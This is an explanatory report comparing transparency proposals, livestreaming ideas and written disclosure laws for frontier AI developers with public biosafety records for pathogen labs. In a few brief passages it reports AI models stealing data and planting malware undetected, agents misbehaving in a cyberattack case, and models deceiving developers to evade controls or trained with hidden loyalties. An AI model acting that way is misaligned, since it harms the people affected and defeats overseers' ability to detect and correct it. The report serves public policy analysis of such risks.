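# Transparency and livestreaming requirements for frontier AI and biotechnology labs, and the security arguments against them

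## What labs would have to show, and where the idea comes from

Transparency requirements oblige laboratories doing risky research to let outsiders see some of their work. The mildest proposals for artificial intelligence and biology would have a company publish a document describing how it tests its systems for danger. The most demanding would have it stream video from inside its building all day to anyone with an internet connection. Supporters hope that people who know others are watching will misuse dangerous technology less often, and that outsiders will catch what insiders miss or hide. Critics reply that the watching public includes thieves, rival states and would-be attackers.

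### What the labs hold and who might misuse it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. During training, they run vast amounts of text and other data through a network on thousands of specialised chips, and software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can often undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

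Developers also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make AI training or use more effective. These are often short enough to memorise, unlike weights, which fill very large files. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, argues in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* that if researchers regularly enter and leave a guarded data centre, most of the algorithms will leave with them.

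High-containment labs are built to handle dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3 or 4 (BSL-3, BSL-4). BSL-3 labs handle microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. BSL-4 labs handle agents such as Ebola virus, and their staff work in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets. Scientists in both kinds of lab study how pathogens infect and spread, and test drugs and vaccines against them. They keep live stocks of the organisms, along with protocols, the step-by-step procedures for growing, altering and testing them. Protocols are easier to take out of the building than vials because they can be emailed or memorized. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that controls on dangerous biology still focus on access to materials, although information and technology are increasingly the main security concern.

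Insider misuse is harm done by someone with authorised access to a lab, whether a single employee or its leadership. In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of staff with access to them, and federal agencies vet the same people. Bostrom links the growth of such controls to the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a scientist at an Army laboratory. The AI Futures Project fears that executives at an AI company, or a government pressuring them, could train a model to have a hidden loyalty.

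Outsiders can do harm too. A thief or hacker might take model weights or a biological sample, and a reader might learn how to do harm from what the lab publishes. The second danger is called an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Openness makes insiders' conduct easier to notice, but it also gives outsiders more information they could misuse.

AI developers also face the risk that their models will do damage nobody asked for. Fortune (2026) described two incidents at AI companies, one in which models stole data and another in which they planted malware, neither of which was detected when it happened. Fortune objected that the companies racing to build the models also evaluate their safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public should know. This is a fair complaint about disclosure but a weaker argument for cameras, because if people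 with full access to the systems missed both incidents, public video of their offices would hardly have helped.

### Four choices

Every proposal has to specify what a lab shows, to whom, how soon, and whether participation is mandatory.

A lab can disclose its results without disclosing its methods. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposes that a developer tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, without revealing how the model got there. Redaction similarly withholds part of a single document, with the lab or a regulator removing passages on stated grounds before others see it.

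Public disclosure means publishing documents or records that anyone can read. Managed access lets a small number of inspectors check a claim under agreed limits, so the lab can keep some things covered.

Unlike a yearly report, continuous observation means that the public or an inspector watches or logs a lab's work as it happens. Livestreaming is continuous observation by video that anyone can watch with little or no delay. A delay gives someone time to remove a dangerous detail, but it also means that no viewer can interrupt an act in progress.

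The Foundation for American Innovation says that governments could enact each of its measures or companies could adopt them voluntarily. A lab that volunteers can stop, and it has the most reason to stop when openness would embarrass it. Fortune made the same point about incident reports, noting that nothing guarantees a company will disclose the next incident.

Three arrangements show how far apart the answers can lie.

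| | Published safety policy | Live research log | Public camera feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab shows | Its written rules for testing and for limiting risk | Experiments, code, data or notebook entries | Rooms, equipment and people |
| Who sees it | Anyone | Anyone, or only approved inspectors | Anyone |
| How soon | When the lab publishes or revises it | As staff do the work | Within seconds |
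| Whether it is compulsory | Companies began voluntarily; some laws now require it | Mostly a proposal, with some voluntary use in science | Voluntary where it exists at all |

The camera feed is the most open of the three in audience and speed, but for an AI developer it may also be the least informative. A training run takes place inside chips, so video of the office shows only people typing. An unauthorised experiment would leave its trace in the log. Work in a high-containment lab is more visible because people handle vials and use freezers, so a camera captures more of what matters, though it cannot identify what is in a tube. A single rule for both industries would have to account for this difference.

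### Brin's two cities

The novelist and futurist David Brin set out the best-known argument for mutual visibility in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Its opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, imagines two cities of the near future with a camera on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city the police watch the footage, while in the other any citizen can view any camera, including those in police headquarters and the room where officers watch the screens. An officer there who arrests a teenage shoplifter takes great care to respect his rights because she knows that strangers may be watching.

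The story rests on Brin's argument that criticism is the only remedy people have found for grand mistakes. Leaders hate to hear it, so he argues that openness has to be enforceable against the powerful. In his view, cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says, but it is still undecided whether ordinary people will get to use them.

Brin's own evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The chapter reports that crime in and around the watched zones of King's Lynn, an English town, fell to one seventieth of its former level after the authorities installed sixty cameras that fed police headquarters. Taken at face value, the figure bears on whether people behave better when watched, but not on whether the public should do the watching. A closer parallel to a lab feed is Kindercam, a service of the late 1990s that let parents log in with a password and watch their child's day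 care live, although the operator still chose who could watch.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Privacy and Power* (2008), objected that mutual disclosure fails when the parties are unequal. A police officer who sees a citizen's identity card can search databases and open a file, but the citizen gains nothing comparable from seeing the officer's card. Schneier still wanted cameras trained on police and on offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He cited the case of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old who secretly recorded his own interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that the questioning took place. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo a deal for seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

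Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that markets, science and democracy all fail to the extent that secrecy obstructs them. The two writers are closer on laboratories than their quarrel suggests. Schneier's reasoning supports opening large AI companies and state biology programmes to view because they are powerful, but it is also a reason not to show individual technicians' faces to millions of strangers, since the technicians have little power.

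Brin calls the claim that candour always beats secrecy an absurd overgeneralisation. Cosmic Log's *How Watching the Watchers Could Help Stop Big Brother* (2025) reported him telling a science-fiction convention that too many of the book's chapters remained relevant. An essay in Gizmodo applies the idea to laboratories using Michael Crichton's thrillers, in which scientists cause disasters by rushing some feat in secret and so escaping criticism. Novels are poor evidence about real labs, but the essay does express the hope behind open research, which is that criticism can prevent such disasters.

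### Bostrom's conditional case for surveillance

While Brin feared what the powerful do unseen, Bostrom was more concerned with what a single person might do. In his paper, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far more capable of preventive policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

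Bostrom argues that if anyone could kill millions with common materials, punishment would not be enough, because a few people would act even if they were certain to get caught. The state would have to stop them beforehand. That is a hard standard for any camera scheme, because a recording that only identifies the culprit afterwards would come too late.

In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review whatever looks suspicious and can send police. A footnote suggests a version in which a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip and vote on whether it deserves investigation; ten votes would be enough to send it to the authorities. This is the closest the paper comes to public viewing, and the citizens would see only clips the software had selected.

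Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, names despotism and timid conformity among the drawbacks of surveillance, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, although people sometimes cite the paper as a plea for total surveillance. He also says that domestic surveillance does little when the danger comes from states with strong incentives to strike first. For the nearer term he suggests partial measures, such as monitoring scientists within labs, wider background checks and better systems for whistleblowers. He also describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system operates and each decision-maker receives only the information they need. This is much closer to managed access than to a livestream. The paper supports watching some laboratories closely, but its concern with information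 hazards is a reason to keep the footage from the public.

### Shadrach and the livestreamed world

Samuel Shadrach combines Brin's public audience with Bostrom's total coverage. *Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (2026) describes a world with zero privacy for everyone, in which, at the extreme, every person is on a public livestream at all hours. The most immediate motive is to help enforce a pause on developing more powerful AI. Governments can already watch chip factories and large computing clusters, but individuals learn only what governments choose to pass on, and Shadrach regards neither the American nor the Chinese intelligence agencies as fully under democratic control. If a government were itself racing towards superintelligence, its surveillance would restrain nobody, and citizens would need to see the projects for themselves.

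The essay then explains why they cannot. A government could seize cameras inside its borders, so the watchers would have to recognise faces from abroad, at distances of up to 10,000 kilometres. Shadrach estimates that this would take a camera with a million billion pixels and does not expect one within ten years. One reader replied that a single telescope would need an aperture about 500 metres wide to make out details of three millimetres from 2,500 kilometres away. Another mentioned that buildings would block the view, which is the more serious obstacle for laboratories because even a perfect camera overhead would show only the roof.

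Shadrach's political argument does not depend on the telescope, because a lab can stream from the inside with ordinary cameras if its owner agrees or the law requires it.

### Livestreaming labs in proposals and in law

Explicit proposals for such a stream are very rare. Shadrach writes about everyone and treats AI projects as the urgent case, while neither Brin's opening chapter nor Bostrom's paper calls for a public feed from a research lab. The AI Futures Project's "total research transparency" would open nearly all frontier AI research to the public at once, but through records rather than video. The clearest plan for cameras comes from biology. Centuriae's *Live Sciences* describes repeating published experiments on nutrients and growth with an electronic notebook that anyone can follow in real time, and with cameras mounted on the equipment and worn by the experimenter. The plan is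 voluntary and is meant to make experiments reproducible, not to prevent misuse.

No law appears to require a frontier AI developer or a high-containment lab to livestream its work to the public. Some labs have internal cameras, but these are for the labs' own staff.

Brin observed that disputes over openness nearly always take the same form. One side calls a group dangerous and wants to see inside it, and the other replies that exposure would threaten some vital good. Opponents of livestreaming labs make three versions of this reply. The first is that people who would otherwise lack the skill to cause mass harm could learn it from open research. The second is that competitors and hostile governments could obtain proprietary knowledge, and a company or country could lose its technical lead. The third is that footage of doors, equipment, routines and faces could help someone steal from a lab,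 sabotage it or attack its staff.

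## Written disclosure laws for frontier AI developers

The disclosures that governments now require from AI developers are written. California's law took effect in January 2026, European rules became enforceable for new models the same year, and laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply in January 2027. In each place, the company describes how it handles its worst risks, the public can read an edited version, and officials receive some of the rest in confidence.

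### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers two sizes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most duties fall on the large ones. A start-up that trained such a model but had little revenue would have to publish a few basic facts at release, but no safety framework. The legislature acknowledged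 in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that addressing those risks might require another law.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

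Large developers must publish two kinds of document. The frontier AI framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The transparency report comes out with each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must list basics such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

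Other material goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Developers of either size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. Developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will produce a yearly report on incidents, using anonymised, aggregated information.

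The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if nobody was hurt. If an AI agent broke into another firm's computers but hurt nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the break-in would count only if the agent had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

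SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. This is the law's most important addition, because it turned companies' voluntary promises into duties that the Attorney General can enforce in court. It also gives companies' lawyers a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

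### New York and Illinois

The maximum penalties in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The firm also found that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the state's legal code lists an effective date of January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

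The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's model in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the large developers' expense. Each large developer must file a statement identifying itself and its major owners or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules requiring further reports or publications, so New York could require more openness later without passing another law.

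Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the law's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

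The auditor checks whether the company published what it had to publish, followed its framework and maintained adequate internal controls, but not whether the model is dangerous. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year by following it. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that neither expected it to be a heavy burden.

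Lawyers disagree about whether the three states have produced one system or several. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden described an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), saw a common regulatory model taking hold. The documents companies publish are nearly uniform, so readers can compare companies regardless of which state's form they used. The laws differ mostly in deadlines, audits and offices.

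### The European code

The European Union asks companies for far more detail but promises the public less information. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but companies that refuse must still comply with the act. The code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

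That chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), centres on a Model Report, which a company gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report covers the model's architecture and training, the principles it should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. In the report, the company justifies its decision that the risks are acceptable and lists the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. The company also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as how the company scored it, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

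The company must generally update the report for its most capable models every six months. The AI Office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one if it believes the company is acting in good faith.

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach includes the theft of model weights even if no one is hurt, a case that California's definition leaves out. The company must provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission has since issued a standard form for these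 reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

The public receives less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. A separate chapter on transparency covers technical documentation for the AI Office and for businesses that build on a model. It recommends but does not require public release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

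| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Companies with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What the public gets | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary for managing risk |
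| What only officials get | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | Same | Same | Full Model Reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days |
| Largest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
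| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Registration starts January 2027; frameworks and audits, January 2028 | Enforceable for new models; for existing ones from 2027 |

The European dates come from SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The maximum European penalty for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, while California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum.

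### Who decides what to black out

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. New York and Illinois adopted the same grounds, which closely match opponents' objections to livestreaming. Public safety covers dangerous know-how, trade secrets cover proprietary methods, and cybersecurity covers some of the information that would help a thief. The legislatures accepted these objections as reasons to redact passages, but still required developers to publish the rest.

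The developer decides what to redact. No official approves a redaction in advance, and readers cannot appeal one under any of the three acts. An attorney general could argue in court that a heavily redacted document no longer complies, and a judge could test the redactions against the word "necessary". But the state would first need a reason to suspect what had been redacted. Trade secrecy is probably the easiest ground for redaction to stretch, since almost any unpublished detail might help a competitor. Companies have also gone to court to resist compelled disclosure.

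As safeguards, the company must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. Suppose a framework explains how the company tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The company could black out the test questions and explain that they would guide an attacker. If it blacked out the score instead, readers would know that a score existed and could ask why disclosing it would be dangerous. However, the company must describe redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it might claim that even naming the subject of a cut would reveal too much.

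A larger weakness is that companies can often avoid redacting anything, because the state laws require only summaries of risk assessments. A company can leave a detail out of a summary without marking the omission, giving a legal ground for it or keeping a record of it. The redaction rule therefore helps readers least with the test results, which they would most like to see.

New York's original RAISE bill would have given the public a redacted safety protocol and let the state's attorney general read the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version dropped this. In Illinois, the auditor reads everything, but the company sends state officials a redacted audit report and may still give them a redacted version when they ask for access. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier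 model, plus five years.

In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Companies may remove anything from the public summary that would weaken safety or security measures or expose sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to mark or explain what they removed. European readers may therefore not notice omissions, which American readers can see. But the AI Office has the full text, whereas American state officials may know no more than the public does. Combining the two approaches would take little extra work, since companies already prepare both a full version and a public one.

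### One framework through the process

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of how the Californian system works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed version 2, which OpenAI had published on April 15, 2025. The policy was voluntary then, so OpenAI could have ignored it, though doing so would have caused some embarrassment.

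Since January 2026, SB 53 has required OpenAI to keep a framework on its website and follow it. If OpenAI raised the level of danger at which extra safeguards apply, it would have 30 days to publish the new text and explain the change, and anyone could compare the two versions. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under the framework. It can include these in a system card, the long technical document developers often issue with a new model. Its assessments of risks from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot read them.

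Outsiders can then compare the promise with what the company published. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, did this in September 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If the Attorney General agreed, the state could argue that OpenAI's transparency report was deficient and that the company had also broken its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

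The allegation remains unproven, but the Midas Project could make it without an inside source or a technical test because the framework gave it a public standard to apply. It could establish only that no assessment had been made public. OpenAI may have done one and withheld it, or never done one, which would be very different failures.

### What the laws have produced so far

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before the laws required them. The Future of Life Institute's comparison listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated before Newsom signed SB 53. It listed none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

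A framework can now legally bind the company that wrote it, and companies have adapted. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaking the voluntary policy would arguably not violate the statute. The separation may be sensible, but readers now need to know which of a company's commitments carry a penalty if broken.

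Nobody outside government knows how many critical safety incidents companies have reported to California. The state's first summary is not due until 2027, with New York's following in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will not name companies, so readers will not be able to tell how many incidents each developer had.

California has begun enforcement with OpenAI, although the disclosure rules may not be its main tool. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena in late September 2026, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state was already investigating several incidents arising from the operations of OpenAI and its models, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid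 growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more detail about model security while the company was disclosing more cases of agents misbehaving. A subpoena can obtain documents that companies don't have to publish, including the unredacted texts that SB 53 requires them to keep.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office alleged in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also called OpenAI a public nuisance in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine that does not require a company to have failed to file a report. The allegation of deceptive safety claims is closer to SB 53, which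 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but older consumer law also forbids deception. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of company openness, were falling before the state laws took effect. Stanford researchers lead the yearly index, which scores developers on what they disclose about how they build models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Some of the drop may reflect a harder test and a different set of companies, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also counts disclosures about training data and computing power, which California's SB 53 does not require, so a company could comply with the law and still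 score badly.

### The fuller proposal and the federal bills

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for TIME in October 2024. They disagree about much else in AI policy, so their agreement on disclosure carried some weight. The laws have since adopted parts of each measure the article proposed.

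The state laws don't require prompt public notice of a major new capability, which was the most distinctive of the earlier demands for disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so it could use a much more capable model internally for months, reporting the risks to officials every quarter without telling the public. This delay matters a great deal for insider misuse because a model's first users are the developer's own staff.

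Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish a model specification, which sets out the goals and rules they want their models to follow. None of the three states requires one, while in Europe companies submit it to the AI Office. A published specification would let outsiders compare a model's conduct with what the company intended, and would make a hidden loyalty harder to pass off as intended behaviour, though it would not reveal the loyalty itself.

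The third measure was the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough. The European Model Report comes close to this because a company has to justify its decision and say what would change it. The American laws require assessment results but no argument linking them to safety, so a reader may learn that a model passed a test without learning why that is evidence the model is safe enough.

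The last measure, whistleblower protection, appears in SB 53 and SB 315 but not in the final RAISE Act. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a secret training run while fixing a storage fault might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The whistleblower provisions in SB 53 and SB 315 do not protect leaks to the press.

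Congress has considered going further but has not enacted any of the main proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

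The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed, and Restrepo (2026) said in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). President Donald Trump also laid out a self-regulatory safety framework, and Duball reported that companies were starting to adopt it in the autumn.

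Whether Congress freezes state laws matters more for openness than which of these bills it passes. Twice-yearly federal audits would be more frequent than Illinois's, but they might not be made public, and a freeze on state law could cost the public the frameworks and reports it can read now. A federal bill could avoid this by keeping the state publication duties as a minimum. SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

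### What a document leaves out

Under all four regimes, the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows. Fortune described two incidents that AI companies failed to detect at the time, and neither would have triggered a report until someone found it. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes no difference to an incident that stays hidden for two months, whereas better monitoring inside the lab would help the company find it sooner.

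The documents also come from the people whose conduct is in question. Such self-reporting exposes negligence tolerably well, because a company that tests carelessly will often leave inconsistencies for a group like the Midas Project to find, but it is poor at exposing deliberate misuse by leaders. Executives who had trained a model to serve them secretly would not disclose this in a transparency report, and a $1 million penalty for lying would hardly deter anyone trying to seize that kind of power. An honest safety team could also write an accurate report about the official model without knowing that a second version existed.

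Written disclosures are also too general to show what a developer does each day. A developer might promise in its framework that two senior employees must approve any copy of the model weights, but someone would have to read the access log to find out whether two people approved last night's copy.

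## Public records of high-risk biology research

American universities publish the minutes of meetings at which a committee approves individual experiments on altered microbes and toxins. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires this only of institutions that take its money. None of the AI laws requires a record that specific. However, a separate law forbids federal agencies to reveal which labs hold which of the most dangerous pathogens.

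### One experiment, from proposal to minutes

NIH has had guidelines since 1976 for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have joined or built. Each institution must set up an institutional biosafety committee to review this work, and at least two members must come from outside the institution. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions post the approved minutes of every meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, and NIH publishes the names and roles of all committee members. Anyone can still request older minutes.

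The sample entries in NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) give a good idea of what such minutes contain. In one, a scientist wants to inject mice with a virus that carries the gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The virus cannot reproduce, and the gene works only in cells that make a particular enzyme, so a worker who pricked a finger should come to no harm.

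The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, registers the experiment with the committee, which works out which section of the guidelines covers it. This experiment also needs NIH's approval, which the institution's biological safety officer requests. The committee then reviews the risky steps, such as handling needles around live animals, and checks that the staff have the right training.

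Next, the committee sets the containment level. Another sample entry, which would suit this experiment, requires biosafety level 2 for the injections and the following 72 hours, then level 1, the lowest, for housing the mice. Finally, the members vote to approve the work, approve it with conditions, or defer it until the scientist provides more information. The minutes list the number of votes each way and any member with a conflict of interest, but they don't have to record who argued what.

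The public reads the minutes some weeks after a meeting, because a committee usually approves them at its next one. *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes for July 9, 2026* (2026), from Southern Research, a research institute in Alabama, record that the committee corrected and approved the minutes of its June 11 meeting. By then, scientists could have been working for four weeks on anything the committee approved in June.

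A neighbour of the mouse lab could read the minutes and learn the scientist's name, the virus, the toxin gene and the precautions, but not whether staff took those precautions. Checking that would require an inspection or a camera in the room. The guidelines also cover only altered genetic material, so a lab that grows an unmodified pathogen does not have to bring the work to its committee under them, although many institutions choose to review such work anyway.

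### What an institution may redact

Institutions may redact private information, trade secrets and other confidential commercial information, and specific details whose disclosure would directly compromise institutional or national security. NIH expects most committees to be able to document their reviews without including such information. It asks for an institution's general location, so that local people know what is going on nearby, but not the building's address.

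Institutions also may not redact certain information, including the names of committee members and principal investigators, grant numbers, and the pathogens a lab uses, if it is already widely available from sources such as published papers. UCLA, for example, tells its researchers that redactions will not cover the investigator's name. California's SB 53 gives AI developers grounds for redaction but does not list information they may not redact. Such a list could stop companies from redacting test scores.

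The institution makes the redactions itself, as AI developers do, and could abuse the security exception. But the minutes only summarise an experiment and can leave out the full protocol, so they are usually less of an information hazard than the paper the scientist hopes to publish.

### Accident reports

Minutes may describe an accident in two sentences. Institutions send fuller reports to NIH, but these are harder to get because the public has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH's comparison of current and proposed rules (2026).

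A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would put incident reports online. An institution would have to notify NIH of a serious incident within 24 hours or as soon as it became aware of the incident, and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents include any possible laboratory infection and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. The institution would then have 30 days from NIH's final response to post the report, so the public might wait two months or more. The policy would also extend committee oversight to natural pathogens that cause human disease.

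NIH's draft reporting form (2026) shows how a detailed public record can leave out what an attacker would most want. The institution would give a timeline of the accident, the pathogen, the protective equipment in use, the training of the people involved and the root cause, in lay language where possible, but would omit the building, the room number and every name except the principal investigator's. Staff would be identified by job title, such as "graduate student" or "animal care worker", though colleagues in a small lab could still guess who was involved.

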